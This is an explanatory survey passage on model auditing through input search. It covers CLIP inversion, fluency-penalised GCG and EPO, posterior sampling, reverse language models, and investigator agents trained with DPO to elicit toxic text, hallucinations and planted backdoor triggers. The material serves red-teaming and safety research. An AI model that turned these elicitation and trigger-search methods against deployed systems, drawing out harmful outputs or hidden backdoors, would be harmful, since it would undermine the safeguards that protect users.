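Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, used the search to look for associations in CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. They chose a text and searched for an image that scored highly with it, using random shifts, colour changes, noise and a smoothness penalty. *Unlocking Visual Secrets* (2024) found CLIP much easier to invert than a classifier at the same depth, possibly because CLIP retains more of the original image.

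A second CLIP model sorted the images into men and women. It labeled 98 of 100 images for "a successful student in university" as men, all 100 for a nurse as women, and only one for a firefighter as a woman. The prompts for high-paying and low-paying jobs each produced at least 96 images labeled as men, so part of this pattern may be a general tendency to depict a person as a man. The second model may also share the first one's associations.

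The search also returned sexual images for innocent prompts, including the names of celebrities. Kazemi and colleagues repeated the search on three CLIP models with the same design but different training data, and counted how many of 100 images per name an automatic checker flagged as explicit. These are the averages:

| Training data | Five actresses and singers | Four male actors |
|---|---|---|
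| OpenAI's private collection | 66.2 | 14.0 |
| LAION-2B, a public collection | 17.2 | 10.5 |
| LAION-400M, a public collection | 36.8 | 11.0 |

This comparison is more informative than any single picture. The prompts and regularizers were the same in each row, so they can't explain why the counts for women differ so much between models. The experiment with altered classes relied on the same logic. Kazemi and colleagues also found that sexual words were among the closest to some of the names in CLIP's text representation, a result that doesn't depend on the image search.

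An ordinary forward test supported another finding. The prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a big kitten chasing a small dog. Other researchers had already shown that shuffling the words of a caption barely changes CLIP's score.

Kazemi and colleagues caution that CLIP doesn't normally generate images, so these associations may not appear in its other uses. The counts also don't measure how strong an association is. If CLIP scored male students only slightly higher than female ones, a search for the highest score could still end on a man almost every time. To measure the difference, an auditor would have to run CLIP on real photographs of male and female students and compare the scores.

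## What changes when fluent text is preferred?

The image searches returned recognisable pictures once a regularizer added some knowledge of what photographs look like. For text, a language model can supply similar knowledge, because it gives every string a probability. An auditor who wants readable inputs can therefore look for the x that minimises

−log p_m(y|x) − λ log p(x)

where p(x) is a language model's probability for the input and λ is a weight. Call −log p_m(y|x) the target cost and −log p(x) the fluency cost. Setting λ to 0 gives the unpenalised search, and setting it to 1 gives the most probable input under the posterior from Bayes' rule.

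### Choosing the weight

Suppose a search has turned up two ten-token inputs for a one-word target (the figures are invented). One is a pseudoprompt with a target cost of 0.1, which means the model gives the target 90% of the time, and a fluency cost of 110. That is 11 per token, about what a random string from GPT-2's vocabulary would cost. The other is a natural question with a target cost of 2.3, or a 10% chance of the target, and a fluency cost of 40. Their totals are equal when

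0.1 + 110λ = 2.3 + 40λ

which gives λ = 2.2/70, or about 0.031. Above that weight the natural question wins.

A larger weight on fluency isn't always better, because it can make the search prefer a fluent prompt that rarely produces the target. For example, a common three-token phrase unrelated to the target might have a fluency loss of only 12 but a target loss of 9.2, which means the target has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing.

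| λ | Pseudoprompt | Natural question | Unrelated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.1** | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.01 | **1.2** | 2.7 | 9.3 |
| 0.1 | 11.1 | **6.3** | 10.4 |
| 1 | 110.1 | 42.3 | **21.2** |

The natural question wins only for values between about 0.031 and 0.25, and Bayes' rule prescribes a value outside that range. Bayes' rule is still correct here, because people type common phrases so often that one of them may account for more occurrences of the target than any single question does. In the example, the phrase is about 1.5 billion times as probable as the question. But there may be billions of ways to ask about the target, and a search for the single best input doesn't account for how many there are.

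Researchers choose the fluency penalty's weight by trial and error. Melamed and colleagues added a penalty to their search for evil twins, tried four weights from 0.01 to 1 and settled on 0.05. The penalised prompts had fewer strange characters, but they matched the original prompt's behaviour more closely than unpenalised ones in only 30% of comparisons. The two searches often started from different guesses by GPT-4, which adds some noise to the comparison. The penalised prompts also still weren't readable. For "When were atomic weapons first used?", the search returned a jumble ending in "when atomic weapons född used".

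A fluency penalty can also improve the match. In *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2022) searched for short prompts that help GPT-2 classify reviews and news articles. They gave the fluency penalty a weight of 0.003 and the task 0.997. Accuracy rose from 87.6% to 88.9% on film reviews and from 75.3% to 86.4% on Amazon product reviews, perhaps because the penalty kept the prompts from overfitting the training examples. The prompts became more fluent but remained far less fluent than ordinary text. On film reviews, their perplexity, which is e raised to the average unweighted penalty per token, typically fell from about 940,000 to about 19,000.

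Fluency weights from different studies aren't comparable. The target loss grows with the length of the target, so a weight that suits a one-word answer may be too small to matter for a paragraph. Studies also differ in whether they sum the fluency loss over all tokens or average it.

### The pull toward short inputs

Each extra token increases the total fluency penalty or leaves it unchanged, because no token has a probability above one. A search that can change the input's length can therefore lower the penalty by deleting words, whether or not they matter to the meaning.

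The best measurements of this effect come from model replies rather than inputs. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) used an exact search to find the single most probable reply to each of 1,000 instructions. That reply was empty 70.7% of the time for LLaMA-7B, a model without instruction training, and 16% and 7.7% of the time for two versions trained to follow instructions.

They argue that this would happen even with a perfect model. Suppose there are 2^100 equally good abstracts for a scientific paper. Each has a probability of about 8 × 10^−31, so an empty abstract that turns up once in a trillion times is by far the most probable single text. Open-ended requests, which have more good answers, were the ones that tended to have empty top replies.

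One remedy is to fix the length of the text. Yoshida and colleagues did this for a translation model and a story model, with lengths of up to 12 tokens, and the most probable texts were almost always fluent once the length allowed a full sentence. GCG already fixes the length, but the auditor must guess a suitable one.

Another remedy is to average the fluency penalty over the tokens. In the example above, the natural question and the unrelated phrase both have a penalty of 4 per token, so the phrase loses its advantage and the question scores better at any weight. But averaging favors repetitive text, because a phrase becomes easier to predict each time it repeats, which lowers the average. Yoshida and colleagues point out that averaging also doesn't help with bad texts of normal length, such as a translation that just copies its source.

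Sampling largely avoids both faults. *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* (2022) drew 1,000 samples for each test sentence and found no excess repetition and only a slight bias toward short text. The faults appeared in the most probable text, which is hardly ever sampled.

### Keeping the whole trade-off

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, found no reliable way to choose λ in advance, so they searched with eight values between 0.1 and 10 at once. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), extends GCG and keeps one input for each value. At each step it makes 32 variants of every input with GCG's one-token swaps, scores all 256 variants under all eight values and keeps the best one for each. A variant of the input kept for one value can therefore replace the input kept for another.

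The population easily gets stuck, so every 30 steps EPO picks a weight at random, keeps only the best input under that weight, and rebuilds the population from it. The search produces a range of inputs, from fluent ones with a weak effect to garbled ones with a strong effect, and a person chooses among them.

In one test, Thompson and colleagues looked for 12-token inputs that would make the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia say "dog". They had to reject any input containing "dog", because otherwise the search often just repeated the word. These are some of the results:

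| Input | Probability of "dog" relative to its strongest rival | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" | 0.2 times | 72 |
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your" | 3 times | 94 |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 26 times | 208 |
| A garbled string beginning "canine reading Bh triv" | 101 times | 18,840 |

Ordinary 12-token passages from Pythia's training data have an average perplexity of about 40, and 121 is one standard deviation above that on a logarithmic scale. The second input is therefore about as fluent as many real passages, and it already makes "dog" the most likely next word. Compared with the second input, the last row has about 33 times the advantage over the rival and 200 times the perplexity.

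The results depend heavily on the random start. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one of Pythia's internal units, changing only the start, and each run's highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. An auditor who leaves the choice of λ until the end can also pick whichever input seems most meaningful, which could bias the audit unless they report the whole range.

### Does the penalty help people understand the input?

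Later tests of EPO mostly use sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into thousands of components called latents. Ideally, each responds to a single concept. The search looks for text that activates a latent instead of text that makes the model produce a chosen output, but the trade-off with fluency is the same.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) contains 715 tasks: 205 latents to activate, 500 short stories in which the search rewrites one sentence to change the next word, and 10 models with planted triggers. The paper also introduces two extensions of EPO, because swapping single tokens often can't turn one good sentence into another. EPO-Assist uses GPT-4o to write new candidates based on the current ones every 50 steps. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation, plus some chosen at random, and uses a second model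 to fill the gaps based on the text on both sides.

EPO-Inpainting activated latents more strongly than plain EPO in 60% of cases. EPO-Assist did so in 57%, but its 95% confidence interval includes 50%. All three versions beat GPT-4o alone on at least 97% of latents. On the stories, where GPT-4o was told the target word, it beat EPO 87.5% of the time and EPO-Assist 83.3%. Gradients seem to help most when the target is something inside the model that nobody can describe well.

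Graham and colleagues also checked whether cross-entropy, their measure of fluency, matches readers' judgments. Five people rated 80 sentences, and the ranking by average rating agreed closely with the ranking by cross-entropy (a correlation of 0.94). Text with very low cross-entropy was usually repetitive, so the benchmark counts only inputs that score between 3 and 9 per token. The upper limit is loose, since a cross-entropy of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100.

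The search still took shortcuts when fluent text was preferred. EPO simply inserted the target word into the sentence in eight of 20 sampled stories, and EPO-Assist did so in two. In a story about a healthcare plan that might prove "rash", meaning hasty, EPO mentioned shingles, which suggests the word's other meaning, a rash on the skin.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) tested the value of the penalty more directly. Its method starts by building inputs from words the model predicts. It then alternates between GCG's swaps and swaps drawn from the model's predictions, and increases the fluency penalty as the search goes on. On 486 latents, ADAPT found stronger inputs than GCG 70.4% of the time and than EPO 78.6% of the time.

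GCG also beat EPO in this test, on 63.2% of latents, although EPO had beaten GCG on 92.4% in ContextBench. The main reason is probably that ContextBench discards inputs outside its fluency range, which removes most of GCG's, while Cardoso and colleagues scored activation alone. They also gave GCG six independent attempts.

They then added a fluency penalty to ordinary GCG. Larger penalty weights led to weaker activations, so the penalty didn't help the search escape dead ends. Three raters, including one author, also judged how clearly the inputs for 60 latents showed each latent's concept. Ratings for GCG were about the same with a penalty of 1 as without one. GCG inputs that activated their latents more strongly tended to receive higher ratings (a correlation of 0.645). ADAPT's inputs were rated higher than GCG's, but the two methods differ in too many ways to attribute this to ADAPT's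 fluency penalty.

This is the best evidence against relying on fluency alone, but the raters had an explanation of each latent in front of them, which may have helped them recognise a concept in jumbled words. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for might benefit more from readable text. A single concept may also need only a few words, while a question or an instruction depends more on how its words fit together.

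### Sampling questions from the posterior

Nando Tezoh and colleagues set λ to 1 and sample from the posterior with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. They describe their work as the first to treat prompt search as sampling, but Shi and colleagues had already sampled prompts with noisy gradient descent in 2022.

They fine-tuned their model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on NQ-Open, a collection of short factual questions and answers. They fine-tuned another copy on the same material with the order of the tokens reversed. Given an answer written backwards, this reverse model writes a question from its last token to its first. The sampler starts from one of these drafts and edits it:

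- With probability 0.6 it replaces one or two tokens.
- With probability 0.2 it inserts a token.
- With probability 0.2 it deletes a token.

Either the ordinary model predicts each new token from the words to its left, or the reverse model predicts it from the words to its right and the answer. Deletions and insertions can change the question's length, which GCG keeps fixed.

The sampler accepts an edit from x to x′ with probability

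min(1, [π(x′) Q(x|x′)] / [π(x) Q(x′|x)])

where π(x) = p_m(y|x) p(x) and Q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. Suppose the current question has a total cost of 42.3 and a one-word replacement raises it to 43.3. The new question is then e^−1, or 0.37, times as probable as the old one. Suppose also that the model predicts the new word with probability 0.2 and the old one with probability 0.05. The sampler would propose this replacement four times as often as its reversal, so it divides 0.37 by four and accepts the edit about 9% of the time. Without this correction, it would visit questions made of easily predicted words too often.

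A language model judged the questions for 371 answers and chose the sampler's question 329 times, PEZ's 23 times, ordinary GCG's 13 times and penalised GCG's 6 times. The sampler's questions were also the most fluent, but the target answer was slightly less likely after them than after the original questions.

### Why the starting point matters

In that comparison only the sampler started from a fluent draft. Nando Tezoh and colleagues also ran its rivals from such drafts, which separates the effect of the prior from that of the start. For GCG, they found:

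| | Random start | Fluent start |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | Gibberish; target more probable than after the original question | More fluent, but still far from natural; target more probable than after the original question |
| With prior | Gibberish; target about as probable as after the original question | Fluency overlaps with that of the original questions; target less probable than after the original question |

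Neither the prior nor a fluent start was enough alone. For the answer "Roger Federer", penalised GCG returned "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel" when it started from random tokens and "who won the world's defeating singles player in tennis?" when it started from a draft. The sampler was slightly better than penalised GCG with a fluent start on both measures, so most of the sampler's large lead in the judged comparison probably came from the start.

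The fluency penalty fails to lead GCG from random tokens to readable text because GCG swaps one token at a time. A word is probable only if it fits the words before it, and here those words are junk, so even a sensible word lowers the penalty very little. GCG therefore keeps swaps that help the target a little or make the junk slightly less improbable. When the search starts from a fluent draft, most swaps would break the grammar and raise the penalty, so GCG rejects them and stays close to readable text.

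Other experiments also show that the starting text matters, though the size of the effect varies. In 90% of comparisons by Melamed and colleagues, GCG ended closer to the original prompt when it started from a guess by GPT-4 than when it started from arbitrary tokens. Cardoso and colleagues found that a start written by the model beat a random one in only 62% of configurations. They tested one start of each kind, chosen because those two had done best and worst in an earlier run. Even from the same start, GCG's results typically varied by a fifth of the strongest activation found in real text.

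The good start makes it unclear how much the sampler itself contributes. Nando Tezoh and colleagues interpret its low acceptance rate of about 2% as a sign that it begins in a region of high probability and refines the question locally. The low rate could also mean that the sampler hardly changes its draft. For the answer "Sebastian Vettel", it returned "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century". PEZ, started from a draft, returned "who the most professional racing driver is in the world?" Two different methods are unlikely to produce nearly the same odd wording unless both stayed close to the same draft.

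The judged comparison didn't include unedited drafts, so it can't show how much the sampling improved them. The reverse model had also learned from thousands of questions like those in the test. An auditor looking for an unknown failure usually has no such collection.

### Sampling instructions

When an instruction must work for several examples, *BayesPO* adds a target penalty for each example to a single fluency penalty. It gives none of these terms extra weight, so the fluency prior has less influence as the number of examples grows. Its sampler keeps the length fixed and changes one position at a time, using gradients to help choose each replacement.

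To avoid getting stuck, BayesPO runs several samplers in parallel at different temperatures. A sampler at temperature T divides every cost by T. If an edit and its reversal are equally likely to be proposed, a sampler accepts an edit that raises the cost by 4 about 2% of the time at temperature 1 and 14% at temperature 2. The hotter samplers can therefore pass through high-cost instructions, and they sometimes swap their current instruction with a cooler sampler's.

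In one test, BayesPO had to fill in the third line of a famous four-line poem by Li Bai. A single sampler started from the poem's first line and stayed there, but nine samplers at different temperatures found the correct line. Using several samplers is a more principled way to handle the problem of the starting point than beginning with a good draft, but BayesPO takes about ten times as long as Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which has a language model write and test candidate instructions.

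The main experiment started from APE's instructions for 24 tasks and used six examples of each. Average accuracy on new examples rose from 60.0% to 63.2%. Accuracy improved on 13 tasks and fell on nine. On one task, naming the second letter of a word, it rose from 10% to 63%. Without that task, the average gain would be only about one percentage point.

Lowering the total loss, which combines fluency and fit, did not reliably raise accuracy. On a task called Membership, BayesPO reduced the loss from 324 to 147, but accuracy fell from 81% to 49%. The new instruction contained a length limit that probably suited the six examples but few other inputs. The prior could not prevent this, because an instruction with an irrelevant condition can still be fluent.

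BayesPO returns only the best-scoring instruction, so its results, like the question sampler's, don't show how varied the posterior is.

### Readable text can still mislead

A language-model prior makes text readable if the search starts somewhere sensible or can make large enough changes, but it doesn't make the text relevant. A fluent sentence has an equally low fluency loss whether it is about the right subject or the wrong one. Only the target loss distinguishes the two, and at a weight of 1 the fluency loss may outweigh the target loss.

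Nando Tezoh and colleagues list 13 of the sampler's questions with the model's answers, and only two led to the intended answer. A question about when Texas joined the United States became "when did the t book first be around", and the model answered "around 1960". A question about a football game between Michigan and Ohio State became one about an episode of *Friends*. The 13 may not be typical. Unpenalised GCG did no better on the same items, so part of the problem may be that a model this small often gets the original questions wrong too. But an auditor who read only the sampler's questions would draw the wrong conclusion about what leads to the intended answer.

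Even when an input is readable, it may be unclear why it works. Shi and colleagues found that putting `Kubrick, "The Shining` in front of film reviews raised GPT-2's accuracy at judging their sentiment from 66.5% to 87.5%. The phrase is related to film but not to sentiment. Their analysis suggests that effective prompts share a topic with the task and correct the model's bias toward certain answer words. In BayesPO's experiment, one task was to choose the larger of two animals. The instruction to "take two numbers and find the one that is more significant" raised accuracy from 51% to 66%, though someone who saw only that instruction would guess that the task was about numbers.

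The same gap appears in ContextBench's tests with planted triggers, where there is a true cause to find. Graham and colleagues trained a model to answer science questions wrongly whenever the word "flower" appeared, then used EPO to search for inputs that produced wrong answers. EPO found the word in 5.1% of cases, compared with 2.5% for GCG, but they scored only 50 inputs per method, so the difference is about one input. Neither method found triggers of two or three tokens, probably because part of the phrase has no effect, so finding it doesn't guide the search toward the rest.

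EPO did find other inputs that made models answer wrongly. Some inserted a different question or task before the real one, which confused the model. Another began "Japanese women embody and project strength", which has no obvious connection to the trigger or the questions. All of these count as successes under the objective, which measures only how readable an input is and how often the wrong answer follows, so an input that confuses the model can score as well as one that contains the trigger.

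## Can a trained model propose the inputs?

GCG, EPO and the Metropolis–Hastings sampler need a new search for each target output. An auditor can instead train one model to generate inputs for any target output. Training takes a lot of compute, but each new target then needs only a few samples. Statisticians call this amortised inference because it spreads the computation over many targets. The inverters described earlier also work this way, but they were trained to recover prompts from outputs that a model had produced. An auditor also needs candidate inputs for outputs that nobody has yet seen the model produce.

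### Reading text backwards

The simplest proposer is a reverse language model, which predicts each token from the tokens that follow it. It computes the probability of a text of T tokens as

p(x) = p(x_T) × p(x_{T−1}|x_T) × … × p(x_1|x_2, …, x_T)

The right-to-left product of probabilities is as valid as the usual left-to-right one. Given a target output, the model works backward and writes text that might come before it. This gives the auditor a fluent draft on the right subject without any search, which is why Nando Tezoh and colleagues started their sampler from such a draft.

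In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors Using Reverse Language Models*, Pfau, Infanger and colleagues (2023) trained a reverse model with 160 million parameters and gave it toxic statements. They used it to guide a beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most promising. They were searching for openings that Pythia-160M, an ordinary model of the same size, would probably continue with toxic text. These openings raised the probability of toxic text more than GCG's strings did, and they were also more likely to work on Llama 2.

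In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained much larger reverse models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on 435 billion tokens. Given a sentence that referred to an unstated reason why Mike quit his job and started a business, the model wrote about a man who had a good job but didn't want to do it for the rest of his life. Given a calculation that three eggs a day make 21 a week, it wrote a word problem about a cat that loves eggs.

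The reverse models ended training with a higher loss than forward models with the same design and data, and the larger reverse model answered 39% of the questions in a trivia test, compared with 57% for its forward counterpart. Yin and colleagues suggest that the words before a token are, on average, more useful for predicting it than the words after it. That can't be the whole explanation, because under the true distribution of text, multiplying the token probabilities in either direction gives the same probability for the whole text. Backward patterns are probably just harder to learn.

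For an audit, the bigger limitation is that a reverse model describes text in general. If the audited model reproduced the statistics of that text perfectly, the reverse model would also describe which inputs lead it to each output, but auditors are often looking for places where it doesn't. If the audited model insults people who ask for comments on a poem, and such insults are rare in the training text, the reverse model is unlikely to propose a poem as the input. The proposer therefore has to learn from the audited model itself.

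### The investigator's objective

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, call their proposer an investigator. Let p_θ(x|y) be the probability that it proposes the input x for the target y. Training tries to maximise

L = E[log p_m(y|x)] + β₁ E[−log p_θ(x|y)] − β₂ E[−log p_m(x)]

where E is an average over targets and over the inputs the investigator proposes for them. The first term is the elicitation reward, which is high when the inputs make the model likely to give the target. The next is the entropy of the proposals, which is high when the investigator spreads them over many inputs. The last is a cross-entropy, the same fluency penalty as before, with the audited model supplying the prior.

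With both weights set to 1, the quantity inside the average is

log p_m(y|x) + log p_m(x) − log p_θ(x|y)

By Bayes' rule, the first two parts add up to log p_m(x|y) + log p_m(y), so

L = average over y of [log p_m(y) − KL(p_θ(·|y) ‖ p_m(·|y))]

The investigator can't change log p_m(y), so it can raise L only by lowering the divergence, which reaches zero when its proposals follow the posterior exactly. This is variational inference, which approximates a distribution that is hard to sample from by adjusting one that is easy to sample from. Without the entropy term, the best investigator would always propose the highest-scoring input, and the auditor would again have only one string, possibly a peculiar one.

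Li and colleagues didn't use weights of 1 in their experiments. In the first one below, β₁ was 0.6 and β₂ was 0.1. For general weights, the ideal investigator proposes x with a probability proportional to

p_m(y|x)^(1/β₁) × p_m(x)^(β₂/β₁)

which here means raising the likelihood to the power 5/3 and the prior to the power 1/6. Suppose one input is twice as effective as another but 1,000 times less probable in advance. An investigator that followed the posterior would propose it 500 times less often. With these weights it would propose the two about equally often. The objective therefore leans towards inputs that work well and away from inputs that people are likely to write.

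### Training on forward runs, then on preferences

Running a model forward takes little compute, so Li and colleagues used forward runs to generate training data. They took a million 64-token passages from FineWeb, a web text dataset, and had Llama-3.1 8B continue each one with greedy decoding. They then trained a second copy of the model, the investigator, to predict the passage from its continuation. With unlimited data, this stage alone would teach the investigator the posterior over passages given a continuation, with the FineWeb passages as the prior. But outputs that the original model rarely produces are also rare in the training pairs. The investigator proposed text on the right subject that often failed to produce the target.

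The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rewards success. For each of 25,000 targets, the investigator proposed five inputs. The researchers compared them in pairs, preferring whichever gave the target a higher probability, and trained the investigator to maximise

log σ(β [log p_θ(x_w|y)/p_ref(x_w|y) − log p_θ(x_l|y)/p_ref(x_l|y)])

Here x_w is the better input, x_l is the worse one, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and p_ref is the investigator before the round. Training makes the better input more probable relative to the worse one, and β limits how far the investigator moves from p_ref. In the derivation, this limit is a penalty for departing from the audited model's own prior, p_m(x). In the algorithm, it keeps the investigator close to what it learned from the training passages.

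### "Repeat after me"

DPO often taught the investigator a single trick, which was to ask the model to repeat the target. For the target "over the lazy dog", the input "The quick brown fox jumps" works well, and so does "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog". The request to repeat is fluent and effective, so it scores well on both the reward and the fluency penalty. But it would work about as well for any other text, so the auditor learns only that the model can copy, not whether the model is disposed to write the target.

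Proposing a request to repeat the output is sometimes correct, because the true posterior also includes such requests. Suppose that one prompt in 10^12 asks the model to repeat a certain insult, which it always does, and that one prompt in 10,000 asks for comments on a poem (the figures are invented). If the model gives the insult after one poem request in a million, poem requests cause it 100 times as often as requests to repeat do. If it gives the insult after only one poem request in 10^10, requests to repeat cause it 100 times as often as poem requests do. An auditor with samples from the true posterior could therefore take a high share of requests to repeat as a sign that the model seldom gives the insult unprompted. An investigator that has collapsed onto the repetition trick would propose it in both cases.

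To find other strategies, Li and colleagues ran DPO several times, each time from the supervised investigator, and penalised what earlier rounds had found. The reward in each new round is

log p_m(y|x) − λ log p_prev(x|y)

where p_prev is the average of the investigators from all earlier rounds and λ is β₁ − β₂, or 0.5 here. Suppose a request to repeat has a log-probability of −0.1 of producing the target, while a natural opening has −1.0. Suppose also that the earlier investigator would propose the request with log-probability −10 and the opening with −40. Their rewards are −0.1 + 5 = 4.9 and −1.0 + 20 = 19, so the natural opening now wins easily.

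The procedure is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly solves a linear approximation of the objective and mixes each solution with the earlier ones. The penalty comes from approximating the entropy term, whose derivative with respect to the probability of an input x is −log p_prev(x|y) minus a constant.

Li and colleagues tested every stage on 4,096 continuations of web passages that the investigator hadn't seen. The elicitation scores are based on log p_m(y|x), so values closer to zero are better:

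| Investigator | Average score | Average of the best score per target | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (ordinary DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

Ordinary DPO made the proposals more effective but cut their entropy by more than half. The combined investigator's best proposals were the strongest, presumably because different targets need different strategies. Its entropy of 1.432 is the mean of the four rounds' entropies, and nearly half comes from round 2, whose proposals were less effective than the supervised investigator's.

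One target was an encyclopaedia passage on the red panda that starts mid-sentence with the word "long" and then gives the animal's weight and habitat. The supervised investigator proposed a zoo's description of the animal. Round 1 produced a near copy of the target. Round 2 produced a fact sheet and round 3 a news report about a genetic study, and both broke off after a measurement in feet, so "long" was the natural next word. These two texts are more useful to an auditor than the copy because they suggest that Llama will recite the target's facts whenever a text about red pandas reaches the animal's size. Anyone can check this with a few new texts.

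But entropy measures how varied the wordings are, and many wordings can share one strategy. On a set of fixed hostile sentences, entropy rose from 0.107 in round 1 to 1.697 in round 4, yet all four examples that Li and colleagues print, one from each round, contain the whole target and tell the model to say it. When few other inputs lead to the target, the penalty may just produce new ways of asking for a copy. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem more directly, using a reward that takes into account how explicitly a query asks for the bad behaviour, so that the search favours surprising failures.

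### Behaviours described in words

An auditor usually cares about a kind of behaviour rather than one exact text, so Li and colleagues trained two models. The first writes a response that fits a description of the behaviour, and the second, the investigator, writes a prompt for that response. In a test with descriptions of ordinary chatbot replies, training a single model to write prompts directly from the descriptions brought no improvement over supervised training. The two-step version did slightly better than the prompts that had originally produced the replies.

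For hallucinations, the descriptions came from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often answer wrongly. In each of 3,600 cases, the investigator had 25 attempts to make Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct support the wrong answer. A case counted as a success if a judge model found the false claim in at least one response. The success rate was 81.7% after supervised training, 83.7% after ordinary DPO and 85.2% for the full method.

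Two of the printed examples show how much these successes differ in value. The first involves the misconception that bulls charge because the colour red angers them. The investigator asked what visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull, and the model answered that the cape's movement and colour stimulate the bull to attack. The prompt is an ordinary question that doesn't mention red, so this is good evidence that the model spreads the misconception. The second involves the false claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account of a bite and the model continued the story, which shows little about what it would tell someone who sincerely asked.

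Li and colleagues also took 3,804 descriptions of symptoms from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, and tried to elicit responses that showed those symptoms. The success rate rose from 75.5% after supervised training to 80.7% with the full method. But the example prompts from the DPO rounds are requests to rewrite a passage about someone who can't throw things away, and the passage already contains the symptoms. As with "repeat after me", the prompt supplies the content of the response, but a search for exact copying would miss it because the model rewords the passage. The 80.7% rate shows that the model can write in the voice of a troubled person, but not that it has such traits in its ordinary conversations.

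A judge can also be wrong. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) is a later catalogue of odd model behaviours by several of the same researchers. An early judge for self-harm in that work counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. A proposer rewarded by a judge will tend to find such errors, so the team had people review the search results and revised the judge's instructions over several rounds.

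### How much of the success comes from the prior?

The supervised investigator received no reward for success, yet it reached 96% of the full method's success rate on hallucinations. Most of the measured success therefore came from proposing realistic text on the right subject. Even that success overstates what the search achieved, because the model gives some wrong answers anyway. Li and colleagues don't report the natural baseline, which is how often the false claims appear when someone just asks the TruthfulQA questions 25 times.

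Allowing 25 attempts per case also turns a small success rate per attempt into a large overall rate. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 6.6% per attempt would be enough to reach 81.7%, and 7.4% would be enough to reach 85.2%. Some misconceptions are evidently much harder to elicit than others, because pooling three rounds, for 75 attempts per case, gave 93%, whereas equal, independent chances would have given over 99%. The increase from 85% to 93% is also larger than the whole gain from DPO and Frank–Wolfe, and 75 attempts by the supervised investigator might have produced much of it.

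On the other hand, the success rate may understate what the later stages added. The judge model's average log-probability that a response fitted the description rose from −3.047 to −2.612. This corresponds to a rise in typical probability from about 5% to 7%, a relative gain of roughly half from a low base.

Rahn and colleagues compared their search with the prior alone. Their proposer writes categories of queries, such as queries in Chinese about family roles, and a separate model writes realistic queries that fit each category. Both models learned from public collections of chatbot conversations. As a baseline, the researchers drew categories at random from the natural distribution and kept the one with the most severe violations. With the same number of queries, both of their search algorithms found categories with more severe violations than the baseline did in every setting they tested.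 So a trained search can improve on a good prior, at least when the reward discourages explicit requests.

*PTP* argues against using pretrained proposers, because a proposer trained on natural text will draw its prompts from that text instead of from the audited model's behaviour. It therefore trains its inverse model from scratch. The comparison with a pretrained inverter gives this argument some support. On 100 test prompts, the pretrained inverter's guesses were slightly closer in meaning to the original prompts than *PTP*'s were. But when the researchers ran the guesses through the model, the pretrained inverter's guesses produced responses that overlapped much less with the original responses (a BLEU score of 34 out of 100, compared with 65 for *PTP*).

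However, training from scratch didn't remove the influence of the prior. The overlap between recovered and original prompts was 63 when the real prompts used in the final stage of *PTP*'s training came from the same collection as the test prompts. It fell to 26 when the training prompts came from a different collection, even though there were 30,000 of them instead of 400.

### Do trained proposers cover the posterior?

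The divergence in the investigator's objective is an average over the inputs it proposes, so leaving other inputs out adds little to the divergence. Suppose the investigator covers exactly half of the posterior, in the right proportions, and never proposes the rest. Its divergence is log 2, or 0.69. If it covers only 1%, the divergence is 4.6. The reverse divergence, which averages over the true posterior, would be infinite in both cases. An investigator can therefore score well on its objective while missing most of the ways a behaviour arises.

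Nobody has measured this gap for investigators, because doing so would require a large set of true posterior samples. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured it in *PosteriorBench* for a simpler problem, in which the prompt is fixed and the sampler must produce rare responses. They drew a billion responses from a 0.8-billion-parameter model and picked out those with features such as profanity or an unexpected Chinese character. The selected responses are exact posterior samples, for behaviours as rare as one response in 100,000.

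Supervised training on real examples of the behaviour improved steadily with more compute. Xun and colleagues also tested five more elaborate training methods, most of which, like the investigator, learn from their own samples. Almost none did better than supervised training with the same compute. But examples of rare behaviours take many runs to collect, about 100,000 for each example of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses. Methods that only choose a system prompt need less compute, but they stopped improving while still far from the posterior. Mixing several of the best system prompts covered more of the posterior than using one, without making the samples less realistic. This gives some support for averaging an investigator's rounds. However, the benchmark didn't include Li and colleagues' method, and finding prompts may be harder than finding responses.

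### What a proposer never proposes

DPO can only rank inputs that the investigator has proposed. With five proposals for each of 25,000 targets, one pass produces 125,000 inputs. If the investigator writes a certain kind of input once in a billion proposals, the chance that the pass contains an example to reward is about one in 8,000. Rare behaviours cause a similar difficulty even when the inputs are ordinary, because nearly all proposals fail. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes a smoother reward, the propensity bound, that is meant to help with this.

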